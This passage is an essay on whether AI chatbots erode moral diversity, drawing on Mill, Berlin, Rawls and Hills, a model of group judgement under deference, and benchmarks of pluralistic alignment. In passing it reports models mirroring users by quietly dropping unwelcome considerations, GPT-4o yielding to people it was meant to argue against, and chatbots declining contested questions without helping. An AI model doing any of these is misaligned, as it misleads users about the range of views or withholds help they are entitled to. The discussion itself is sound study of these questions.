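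Mill may also have exaggerated how quickly variety disappears. He warned that Europeans were becoming alike because they read, heard and saw the same things, and he blamed education, transport, trade and the growing power of public opinion. More than 160 years later, European countries still differ widely over whether adult children must care for their parents. Chatbots could have a stronger effect than newspapers and railways did, but moral differences have persisted even though earlier media reached almost everyone.

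### Disagreement without a mistake

Mill's main argument assumes that when two people disagree, at least one of them is missing part of the truth. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected this assumption in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). Suppose one person believes in always telling the truth, while another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful. They can look for common ground, but their aims may remain irreconcilable without either being wrong. The Iranian families in Sweden who kept a relative out of the decision about residential care faced this kind of conflict between honesty and mercy.

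Such conflicts also occur within one person and between political ideals. Berlin argues that complete liberty for the powerful would deny the weak a decent life, so a society that values both liberty and equality has to give up some of each. He concludes that the idea of a perfect world containing every good thing makes no sense, even as a distant goal: "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss."

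If that is right, more knowledge will not always end the disagreement. A daughter could know everything about her father's health and the quality of the care home, and still have to sacrifice some of his freedom or some of his safety. The case for diversity therefore doesn't weaken as people learn more. If every family chose safety, none of them would necessarily be mistaken, but fewer old people in their society would live as they wished.

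Berlin's argument is a reason to regret this loss, but it doesn't establish how much variety to keep. It also makes a chatbot that always recommends the same option look less dangerous in one respect. If both options are good, no family makes a mistake by following the chatbot's advice, and the loss appears only across all the families together.

A common objection is that this kind of pluralism collapses into relativism, the view that moral claims are true only for the person or culture that accepts them. First Things' *The One and the Many* argues that if we simply have to choose among several "true" moralities, it is unclear what "true" means beyond "true for you" and "true for me". The objection is stronger against the claim that several whole moralities are true than against the claim that several values are real. A job's high pay and its distance from home are both real, even if nothing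 settles how many miles the pay is worth. Similarly, the father's freedom and his safety can both matter, whatever anyone thinks, even if no common scale ranks them.

Sidorsky defends Berlin along similar lines in a review of his work. He argues that readers can enter the very different worlds of Homer and Dante and see that their values have objective grounds, although no single scale measures both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many ambiguities in Berlin's account of pluralism, so the defence may depend on which version of pluralism one adopts.

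The American philosopher John Rawls reached a related conclusion in *Political Liberalism* (1993) without denying that moral questions have single right answers. He argued that reasonable people will often disagree because the questions are hard. The evidence conflicts, concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because their experiences differ. A son who watched his grandmother die alone in an institution may understand all the facts his sister does and still reach a different verdict.

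Rawls thought that in a free society such disagreement would be permanent, and that only the oppressive use of state power could keep everyone loyal to one moral or religious doctrine. He concluded that political power should rest on principles that people with different doctrines can all accept. This is an argument against imposing a doctrine, so it applies only indirectly to chatbots, which users can close or ignore. It would apply directly if a government required chatbots to teach an official view of filial duty.

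Rawls's argument gives no reason to stop people from agreeing voluntarily. But if he is right that free reasoning normally leaves people divided, then rapid convergence on one answer to a question like the care home is a reason to check whether something other than reasoning produced it.

### Taking a moral view on trust

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a daughter that she may not move her father while he still understands the decision. If she accepts this without knowing why, she has the right answer, but many philosophers think she lacks something. Alison Hills surveys their explanations, including her own, in *Moral Testimony* (2013). She notes that nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, but that it seems odd to believe that eating them is wrong just because the friend says so, even if the friend is reliable.

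In Hills's account, moral understanding is missing. A person who understands why a moral claim is true grasps the reason for it. She can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and infer the claim from the reason and the reason from the claim. She can also make both inferences in a similar case where the facts are different. If the daughter has only accepted the verdict about her father, she has to ask the chatbot again about an uncle who is lucid in the morning and confused by evening, whereas if she understands why her father's consent matters, she can think about what to do for her uncle herself.

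Understanding also affects how much credit people deserve for what they do. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper with good motives who gives the right change only because someone told him to. She denies that his action has full moral worth, because he doesn't choose it for the reasons that make it right. In an earlier paper, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she described the virtuous person as her own moral compass. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, she contrasted this with merely having access to a compass. A person with a chatbot on her phone can fairly be described as merely having access to one.

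This argument concerns how people hold their views, so it does not directly support diversity. A population where everyone agreed and understood why would fully meet Hills's ideal, while a hundred villages following a hundred different priests would fall well short of it despite their diversity. The argument matters here because convergence through AI advice may be largely moral deference, as suggested by the experiments in which bare recommendations worked about as well as reasoned ones.

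Critics accept that understanding is valuable but doubt that it gives people a reason to refuse good advice. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), objects that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. The daughter would not understand her duties any better if she ignored a reliable answer. Hills agrees that trusting moral testimony can be right for people whose own judgement is poor. In an example she discusses from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it except in the most obvious cases. Jones argues that when women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, he should believe them.

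Another critic, Sliwa, argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks that defining it as a list of abilities to explain and infer is too narrow, partly because this cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A woman who has nursed her own mother may understand what a care home would mean to an old man even if she explains it badly, and her daughter may not gain the same understanding from a chatbot's fluent explanation.

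The case for deference is strongest when somebody else will suffer from a mistake. If the daughter insists on working out the answer herself and gets it wrong, she may have become a better moral thinker, but the mistake harms her father. He has a claim to the right decision, and it is hard to see why her moral development should come first.

Deference makes sense only if the adviser is better informed about the question. A chatbot may well know more than the daughter about dementia, falls and the law, and Hills's argument doesn't count against trusting it on those matters. But it may not know better than she does how to weigh freedom against safety. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the ethics of current AI systems reflects the moral principles of their designers and sometimes their users, because the systems cannot work out which principles they ought to follow. His evidence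 that they cannot do this is thin, since he infers it mainly from the fact that language models predict the next word. But if he is right about where the principles come from, a user who defers to a chatbot defers partly to the company that designed it.

### Agreement as progress

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a fall in moral diversity can be a gain, as it was when astronomers stopped disagreeing about whether the earth moves. The usual example is slavery. It was legal in many societies for most of recorded history, and respected thinkers defended it. No country's law now permits one person to own another. Forced labour continues, but hardly anyone defends it in public. Views about slavery are therefore much less diverse than they were, and almost nobody thinks we should restore the variety.

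A realist can argue that the best explanation for this agreement about slavery is that slavery is wrong. The agreement spans different religions, political systems and economic interests, and opinion has moved overwhelmingly towards it. People who learned what slavery was like from those who had escaped it often came to oppose it, while its defenders relied on false claims about enslaved people. One would expect roughly this pattern if slavery had always been wrong and people gradually came to see it.

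Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths of this kind, can explain the same history differently. Sympathy widened, economies changed, the British navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade, and the northern states won the American Civil War. If the South had won, agreement might have come much later or not at all. The realist can reply that the causes of a belief don't settle whether it is true. Astronomy, for example, advanced partly because merchants needed to navigate, and that doesn't make its findings false. This history doesn't settle which side is right, but an anti-realist can still condemn slavery by standards she holds wholeheartedly and regard its abolition as progress by them. So moral convergence can be good under either theory.

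The way opinion on slavery changed also supports Mill. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery and sent it to their fellow Quakers, who declined to act on it. Quakers in the region did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. For most of those 88 years, only a small minority held the view we now consider obviously right. A chatbot trained on the writing of 1700 and adjusted to please the average reader would probably have told people that owning slaves was acceptable, and it might have persuaded some of the few who doubted it.

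Moral convergence is good if people have already found the right answer, but bad if they haven't. People living through it may not be able to tell which is the case, because nearly everyone feels sure either way. We cannot assume that later generations will keep today's views about animals or the care of old people.

### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Some people who hope AI will help humanity settle its moral questions assume that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. This is a stronger assumption than moral realism. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write that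 the opinions are their own.

Leibo and colleagues mainly criticise coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. They object that this treats moral disagreements as errors that would disappear under those conditions. They call this outlook mistake theory and contrast it with conflict theory, which holds that disagreements often come from incompatible values, interests and ways of life that no amount of reflection would reconcile. Both names come from the blogger Scott Alexander, but Leibo and colleagues give conflict theory a broader meaning than he did.

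Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians can replace that postulate with another and still get a consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues suspect that researchers can likewise work on AI safety and ethics without assuming convergence. They also doubt the axiom, because some disagreements persist among people with more education, information and time to think. People also follow many of their culture's rules without knowing what they are for. A community may punish someone for breaking a pointless rule just as it does for breaking one that cooperation depends on, so its members cannot easily tell by reflection which of their rules any rational person would accept.

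Leibo and colleagues instead use an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise are the stitches that hold different communities together without making them agree. They argue that an AI that promoted a single moral vision could become coercive, because it would treat views that didn't fit as illegitimate.

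The best reply to this criticism is that the axiom is about what people would believe under ideal conditions, which nobody has ever met. Educated people still have limited time, loyalties to their group and an interest in being right, so their continuing disagreement is little evidence of what they would believe without those obstacles. It doesn't support the axiom either, but it leaves the question more open than the criticism suggests.

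Leibo and colleagues also concede that better information and discussion might resolve some disagreements. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones. A brother and sister who seem to have incompatible values may turn out to disagree only about how often their father falls. The practical way to find out is to keep arguing as if agreement were possible. Elsewhere, Leibo and colleagues question the distinction between fact and opinion and say that standards of evidence depend on culture. This is hard to reconcile with their appeal to research on persistent disagreement, since a reader with different standards could dismiss that research.

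Slavery strengthens the reply. In 1850 the US Congress passed a set of laws that eased the conflict between free and slave states, partly by requiring citizens to help return people who had escaped. The laws managed the disagreement for about a decade, but they were a terrible wrong, because the people who suffered for the peace had no say in it. Leibo and colleagues want to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values, but somebody has to decide who counts as "we". They deny that all norms are acceptable, and they note that societies defend certain norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, on practical grounds. A critic will answer that the slaves' claim to be included did not depend on whether including them was practical.

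The reply does not remove the practical case for the quilt, because even if ideal reasoners would eventually agree, actual people have to share hospitals, schools and families before they do. Uncertainty about the axiom is also a reason to keep moral questions open. If the axiom is true, people will probably need dissenters to find the answer they would converge on. If it is false, an AI that led everyone to one answer would be suppressing differences that are not mistakes. An adviser already close to ideal would be an exception, but nobody can yet check whether an AI is one.

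### Agreement that is no longer evidence

When many people agree, we usually take this as a sign that they are right. How much it tells us depends on whether they reached their views separately. Suppose that a daughter asks ten friends whether she should move her father. Assume that there is a right answer, that she starts out with no idea what it is, and that each friend gets such questions right 60% of the time. If all ten judge independently and say yes, the odds that yes is right are

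(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

Now suppose all ten are repeating what the same chatbot told them, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time. The odds that they are right are only 4 to 1, even though the chatbot is a better judge than any of her friends. If she has already asked the chatbot, her friends' agreement gives her no further evidence.

The same thing can happen to a whole community. Imagine 101 people who each answer a yes-or-no moral question and then go with the majority. Everyone has a 60% chance of being right alone. Some of them, picked at random, adopt the answer of a shared adviser who is right 80% of the time:

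| Share who defer to the adviser | Chance that a given person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% |
| 30% | 66% | 81% |
| Everyone | 80% | 80% |

Each person's judgement improves as more people defer, while the judgement of the group gets worse. When people decide alone, their errors mostly cancel out. When enough of them follow the adviser, its errors become the majority's errors. In a large group this happens once more than one person in six defers, because the share of people who are right when the adviser is wrong is then below a half:

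(1 − 1/6) × 0.6 = 0.5

Doshi and Hauser described the same trap for writers. It gives people a reason to keep moral diversity even if they accept that the AI is wiser than they are.

The example overstates how reliable a crowd is, because real people do not judge independently. They share parents, teachers, religions and newspapers, which is what Mill complains about in his remark about London and Beijing. When nearly everyone in a society grew up approving of slavery, having millions of members did not make that society less likely to be wrong about it. The example also assumes that the adviser is only moderately reliable. The community would do better by following an adviser that was right more than 98% of the time. For an anti-realist, "right" has to mean something like "what these people would accept on full reflection", so the example applies only where they would all accept the same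 thing.

Agreement reached through open argument is not independent either, because people hear the same speeches, read the same books and influence one another. A good argument is supposed to have the same effect on all of them. Their agreement is informative because they have checked the argument. If a thousand mathematicians read the same proof and none finds a flaw, their agreement is strong evidence that the proof is correct. But people who accept a theorem because a famous mathematician announced it add no evidence beyond her authority, however many of them there are. Mill made a similar distinction between an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it and one that nobody has tried to refute.

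People who were persuaded of a moral view by a reason can notice when that reason no longer applies. A family that accepted a rule against care homes because the local ones were dirty and understaffed will reconsider when a good one opens. If they accepted the rule because a chatbot recommended it, they may keep it until the chatbot's advice changes. If many people rely on a chatbot in this way, a mistaken view is more likely to become locked in.

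A chatbot can take part in either route. A user who asks it for the best objections to her view, checks what it tells her and argues back is using it for open argument, and it may be more patient with her than her relatives would be. Mill might still have wanted more, because he insisted that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and will defend them in earnest. A chatbot can set out the case for keeping a father at home, but not as someone who has made that promise to her own father.

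Moral views have never spread by open argument alone. Parents, priests and governments have always spread them by authority too, and abolition required a war as well as pamphlets. It is therefore fair to compare one shared AI adviser with the many local authorities it may replace. Those authorities may reason no better than the chatbot, but they make different mistakes from one another, so people who compare them have a chance of noticing the mistakes.

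### What nobody need preserve, and who decides

None of these arguments protects every moral view. Mill's requires that people remember how defenders of slavery argued and why they were wrong, but it gives no reason to want more of them. Berlin warns that complete liberty for wolves is death to the lambs, so a way of life that consists of preying on others has no claim to continue just because it is different. Sidorsky points out that cultural and religious outlooks unavoidably contain factual claims. Some of these are false, and a practice that depends on a false claim loses its justification when people learn the truth.

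A family might believe it is acceptable to hit a confused old man to keep him quiet. If chatbots persuaded every such family to stop, moral diversity would fall but nothing of value would be lost. The practice harms someone who cannot defend himself, and people who have thought about it from his side agree that it is wrong. The belief that children must care for their parents themselves is different, because informed people hold it sincerely, it protects something real, and many who live by it would defend it.

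Other norms are harder to judge. In some families everyone expects a daughter or daughter-in-law to give up her job to provide care, while the sons keep theirs. Some of these women regard this as an honour, while others do it only because they have no choice. A chatbot that urged all of them to refuse would take sides in a real moral dispute, but one that treated the expectation as a custom worth preserving might help keep some of them trapped.

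At present AI companies make most of these decisions. They choose much of the training text, the instructions for raters and which subjects a chatbot will not be neutral on. Lu writes that engineers fundamentally decide which values their products follow. That overstates their control, as he partly acknowledges, because designers often cannot predict what a system will do. But a company that discovers an unintended slant can still choose whether to correct it.

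Mill's own record is a warning against leaving such judgements to one powerful body. He exempted from his principle of liberty societies he considered too backward to improve through free discussion, and recommended that they obey a wise despot if they could find one. This exemption benefited the East India Company, which ruled much of India and employed Mill for most of his career. An AI company that decides which moral views its users are ready to hear would have a similar conflict of interest, since its choices affect its sales and its relations with governments.

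Leibo and colleagues propose dividing the decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, an arrangement called polycentric governance. The developer of the underlying model would keep basic safety limits, and communities could adapt the chatbots they use within wider social constraints. The arrangement would also preserve some of the independence that a single adviser removes, because several bodies with separate powers are less likely to make the same mistake at once.

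It would not settle who speaks for a community. Many of the East Asian carers described earlier faced criticism from relatives for choosing a nursing home. If the critics set the rules for their community's chatbot, a carer who asked it for help would hear the same criticism. She would need access to a system with different rules, and people burdened by a norm would need a say in whether their community's system promotes it. Somebody would still have to set the outer limits for every system. Mill's argument applies to those limits too, so whoever sets them should publish the reasons and let people contest them.

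## How should an AI answer a contested moral question?

A chatbot can help with a contested moral question without drawing all its users towards one view. The most promising replies give the facts plainly, set out the main views with their reasons, and ask questions that users have to answer for themselves. Researchers have measured how well language models represent a range of views, but they have barely begun to measure how such replies affect readers' views.

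### Six replies about the father

Suppose the 100 people who split 50/30/20 over the care home all ask a chatbot, and three in ten people in each camp are open to changing their minds. Everyday advice would probably persuade fewer people, but a higher number makes the effects easier to see.

The chatbot could decline to answer, which would leave the share of people holding each view unchanged until they asked someone else. A daughter who gets no answer about her father may call her brother or open a rival chatbot, and if all the cautious systems decline, the least cautious one could end up advising everyone who asks a chatbot. She also misses out on help that has little to do with values, such as an explanation of her father's legal rights if he can still make his own decisions.

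If the chatbot gives everyone the largest camp's verdict, that camp grows from 50 people to 65. The chatbot could instead vary its verdict in proportion to public opinion, so that half the users hear that the father's choice is final, 30% hear that safety can override it, and 20% hear that children must provide the care. The camps then keep their sizes on average, but about 19 people switch camps because of the answer they happened to get.

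The chatbot could also describe all three views and leave the choice to the user. If users who are open to persuasion pick each view equally often, the two smaller camps grow a little. But they might just as easily pick the first view listed or the most popular one.

Some users will ask for an answer from within a value system, such as what a Confucian or a utilitarian should do. If the answer fits the view a user already holds, it won't move them to a different tradition. But people who share a tradition may come to think more alike, because the AI gives them all the same version of it.

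Finally, the chatbot could ask questions, such as what the father fears about the care home, or how long his daughter can go on as she is. The result depends on the answers, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

| Reply | Split afterwards | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 50/30/20 | 2.8 |
| One verdict for everyone | 65/21/14 | 2.4 |
| Verdicts in proportion to opinion | 50/30/20 on average | 2.8 |
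| The range of views, with equal picking | 45/31/24 | 2.9 |
| An answer from the user's named values | 50/30/20 if it fits | 2.8 |
| Questions | depends on the user | unknown |

### Three kinds of pluralism

Three of these replies correspond to categories of pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems that serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced these categories.

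In Overton pluralism, a model responds to a contested question by describing all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

Answering from a named value system is steerable pluralism. Given a question x and a perspective a, the model has to produce a reply that is consistent with a or follows from it. Varying the verdict in proportion to opinion is distributional pluralism, which requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen group of people would:

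P(model answers y) ≈ P(a member of the group answers y)

The roadmap recommends each of the three for a different purpose. Overton pluralism suits advice, because it encourages people to deliberate. Steerable pluralism suits customisation, and distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a population, for example to test a survey. The daughter needs help with one decision, and a verdict drawn at random does not help her, even if the odds match public opinion.

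All three definitions concern the diversity of a model's output. A model could fully meet any of them while its users' views converged. In the averaging model, views converged even when random answers covered the full range of opinion.

Distributional pluralism also requires someone to choose the group whose opinions the model should match. People in China and Taiwan differ widely over children's duties to an ill parent, so someone would have to decide which population a chatbot should match when it answers in Chinese. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses an invented example to show that matching a combined population can hide large errors. If two communities are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other would approve of moving the father, a model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both communities but still matches the overall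 50/50 split exactly.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. Only 29 specified both the kind of pluralism sought and the people whose views defined success. Just four of those 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four checked coverage separately for different countries or social groups.

### How much of the range do chatbots cover?

The most thorough test of Overton pluralism is *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025). They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Each participant answered three questions. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants'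 statements.

The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. The score for a question is then

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

In the care home case, a reply that satisfied only the largest group would score 1/3. A weighted version, which counts each viewpoint by its number of supporters, would give it 0.5.

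The eight models covered 39% of viewpoints on average, after adjustment for differences between the questions. Their average weighted score was 0.48. A model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The models often failed to satisfy even the majority, so they were not simply repeating its view.

One model often covered a viewpoint that another missed. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight replies covered it, the score rises to 0.69. This suggests that a user could gain more from consulting several chatbots than Russo and colleagues' council of models implied. But part of the rise is artificial, because ratings vary by chance and at least one of eight replies is more likely to pass a threshold than a single reply, even if all are equally good.

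It is also not entirely clear from the scale what people were rating. A woman who believes that children must care for their parents may rate a reply a 3, even though it describes her view accurately, because it also describes views she rejects. If many participants did this, it may be impossible for a reply that is fair to everyone to get a perfect score. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

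A user who reveals her own view may be shown fewer of the others. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's free-form answers to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of them the models' replies included. The replies systematically included fewer once the user had stated a belief. A chatbot can mirror a user in this way without agreeing with her, by leaving out the considerations she would least like to hear, and she will not know that they are missing.

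### Who chooses the list?

Listing a bad view alongside others can make it look respectable. Suppose that one person in the 100 thinks it acceptable to sedate a father so that he can't object to the move, and the chatbot includes this as a fourth view. If the people open to persuasion divide equally among the four views, support for sedation rises from one person to about eight. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that this is difficult for models. On moral questions, however, a user who learns that half the public holds one view may adopt it for that reason alone.

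Another remedy is to exclude some views before presenting the rest. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes a system that uses a fixed moral threshold to rule out impermissible positions, then weighs the remaining considerations in ways that can vary with culture and context. His example is a care robot whose patient has severe cognitive impairment and is resisting essential treatment. Concern for consequences favours sedating him, respect for autonomy counts against it, and a virtuous carer would avoid harsh restraint. The robot chooses minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance.

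Some such compromise makes sense for a robot, because it has to act. But a chatbot that gave every family the same careful compromise would still be giving everyone one verdict, however many moral theories had contributed to it. The threshold is more useful for advice. Yaacov describes only a design, in which the threshold would come partly from moral theories and partly from cases where following a theory leads to plainly indefensible results, and someone has to decide which results count as indefensible.

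The benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues leaves this decision to participants' votes rather than to experts. But the viewpoints then come only from the people who take part, in this case English speakers in one country. A list chosen by vote can also leave out the view that later proves right. Evidence rarely settles a moral question, so in practice the roadmap's definition of a reasonable answer depends mostly on how many people agree. In Pennsylvania in 1688, that test would have accepted the defence of slavery and might have excluded the view of the four men who signed the Germantown protest against it. A list for a moral question therefore needs to include views with few supporters but good arguments, so somebody has to judge the arguments.

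### Answering from a named tradition

Some chatbots already answer from a single tradition. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025) describes two. Magisterium AI relies on papal encyclicals and Catholic doctrine, and Rebbe.io relies on rabbinic sources. Rebbe.io will discuss Jewish dietary law in great detail but won't recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would confuse a legal judgement with a preference. Magisterium AI declines to speculate on questions that divide the Church itself.

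That restraint can help preserve diversity within a tradition. A Catholic daughter who asks about her father could learn what the Church teaches about honouring parents and still have to decide what that teaching requires of her, so Catholic families could go on judging such cases differently. But Lehrer also reports that Magisterium AI leans towards doctrinal conservatism, so its users may get a narrower picture of their faith than they would from a dozen priests.

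Lehrer, who runs the R Street Institute, a US think tank, wants general-purpose AI systems to differ in moral temperament too. He argues that if all systems share the same assumptions, one flaw could spread through billions of them. He offers no test of this in his opinion piece, but his argument resembles the earlier one about a shared adviser whose mistakes become the majority's.

General-purpose models represent a given perspective less faithfully than their fluency suggests. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested three families of small open models by showing them examples from one person or other source and asking them to predict the next. They compared each model before and after its developer tuned it to follow instructions. Tuning made predictions significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. The researchers suggest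 that tuning may give models such strong expectations that new information about a person can't override them.

One of the tasks was to predict individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. After seeing up to about 20 of a person's other answers, the instruction-tuned models predicted the next one correctly 39% to 41% of the time. The researchers then retrained the raw models on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, rewarding them for matching the whole range of answers. The retrained models were correct 42% to 44% of the time. They still got most answers wrong, so a personalised moral adviser built on them would frequently attribute to the daughter a view she doesn't hold.

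Some tests of steerability would reward a model for ignoring disagreement within groups. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes two standard tests of steerability. In the first, the model is given a moral dilemma, such as whether to steal food to feed orphans, and a perspective, such as the right to life, and must give the response that best reflects that perspective. In the second, the model must predict a demographic group's most common answer to a survey question. A model with a perfect score on the second test would attribute that answer to every member of the group, so if 55% of elderly Chileans held one opinion about care homes, the model would attribute it to the other 45% as well.

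A correct answer also doesn't show that the model reached it from the right values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one domain models with similarly accurate outputs differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the organisation's policy. The same could happen with moral advice. A model asked to answer as a Confucian might advise against the care home because it puts the father's autonomy first, then add a sentence about filial piety. The user would get a Confucian verdict for a liberal reason, and would be misled in the next case where Confucian and liberal values lead to different verdicts.

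*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the model's verdict with a reference standard, which makes little sense for a question on which reasonable people disagree. Only 10 tested whether the model's verdicts were reasonable, and only 13 tested whether it could adopt different moral outlooks on request.

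### Questions instead of answers

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 that an AI adviser should question people as Socrates did and leave the conclusions to them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, summarise what their Socratic adviser would do:

1. Supply facts that bear on the decision.
2. Point out when the user is using a moral term loosely.
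3. Notice contradictions and faulty inferences.
4. Detect biases that distort the user's judgement.
5. Suggest how to carry out a decision, with examples of what others have done.

The adviser would typically ask questions such as "What makes you think that?" and "What about this other reason?" If the daughter thinks that moving her father would be disrespectful, it might ask what she means by respect, and whether leaving him alone for nine hours a day is consistent with it. The adviser has no list of values, its own or the user's, from which to derive a verdict.

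Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend this design by distinguishing authority machines, which issue moral instructions for users to follow, from inspiration machines, which draw users' attention to something and let them judge it. Similarly, if Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. Landes et al. class advisers that work from the user's own stated values as authority machines, because a user can accept such advice without seeing how it follows from those values.

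In the experiments described earlier, bare recommendations changed people's judgements about as much as recommendations with good reasons did, so a chatbot cannot prevent moral deference just by explaining its answer. Many users will skip the reasons and adopt the verdict. The best argument for asking users questions instead is that it gives them no verdict to adopt.

A chatbot that asks questions instead of giving answers can still influence users' moral views. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that a question can carry an instruction, as "Are you sure you want to order steak?" does. Asking a daughter "Have you considered how frightened he will be?" steers her as surely as a recommendation would, and less openly. If a chatbot asked every family that question, their views could converge even though it had never expressed one. A plain statement can also prompt thought if the user treats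 it as something to examine. The effect depends on the user's attitude to the reply, which a designer can influence only indirectly.

It is hard to get users to take the right attitude toward a Socratic adviser. They will defer to it if they regard it as an expert and ignore it if they think it is guessing. For example, Sonja laughs when Rahij, who always makes the same joke, asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she checks when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing. Thinking through a moral problem is also tiring, and people don't enjoy having their inconsistencies pointed out. The case for Socratic advisers remains largely philosophical. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai report no experiment on whether such an adviser improves people's moral thinking or keeps their views diverse.

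### CONSIDER

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues at the University of Oxford built CONSIDER, a tool that combines questioning with open disagreement, for conflicts such as those over abortion, immigration and war (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). They call a moral disagreement radical when people's positions are part of their identity, discussion doesn't resolve the conflict, and each side may try to silence the other. Many people avoid these subjects, so they seldom hear a serious case against what they believe.

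CONSIDER is a web-based prototype that runs on Meta's Llama 3 and works in five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
3. A second agent writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values, commitments that are not negotiable, and a main reason for rejecting the user's view.
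4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to establish whether the dispute is about facts or about values.
5. Other models analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and which moral considerations came up.

The third stage guards against mirroring. An opponent invented during the conversation might gradually adopt the user's wording and assumptions, much as GPT-4o yielded to the people it was supposed to argue with in the experiment by Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues. A profile written beforehand gives the arguing agent a position to hold.

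Hohnen-Ford and colleagues count CONSIDER as a success if it helps users understand their own values and the opposing ones, whether or not anybody changes their mind. They take this aim from Mill. Some other researchers have used chatbots to reduce polarisation, and judged them by how far participants moved towards the middle of a scale. A tool that succeeds by that standard is designed to make people's views more alike. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration may have reconsidered, or may only be tired or deferring to the machine.

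CONSIDER may not achieve its aim. In the averaging model, a chatbot that always argued for the opposite view reduced the spread of views the most, and CONSIDER might likewise reduce the spread of views among people who are open to persuasion. It might also entrench others, since people sometimes hold a belief more firmly when it matters to their identity and someone attacks it. The CONSIDER paper acknowledges this second possibility. It also warns that its model may generate opponents from a narrow range of moral outlooks, in which case everyone who opposes abortion, for example, might face much the same imaginary opponent.

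So far, sixteen experts have tried CONSIDER, at a February 2026 seminar that the researchers used to identify risks. No controlled study has yet measured whether it clarifies people's values. The researchers call for experiments and longer-term studies. These studies should record the spread of participants' views as well as the average.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. One reason it gives is that so many people use Claude that nudging them towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Where informed people disagree because of their values, Claude should by default offer balanced information and not volunteer an opinion, but Anthropic does not want false balance where the evidence is clear.

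Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly and give more attention to those with more support. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, which the models should not treat as open questions. Meta announced a similar aim for Llama 4, to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted in Poole-Dayan et al.).

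These rules mostly favour Overton pluralism, but they would produce different replies about the father. Under OpenAI's rule, the belief that children must do the caring themselves gets the least space because it has the fewest supporters. That limits false balance but makes it harder for a minority view to gain support. Meta's wording suggests two sides, but the care-home question has at least three, and questions in the benchmark typically had about six.

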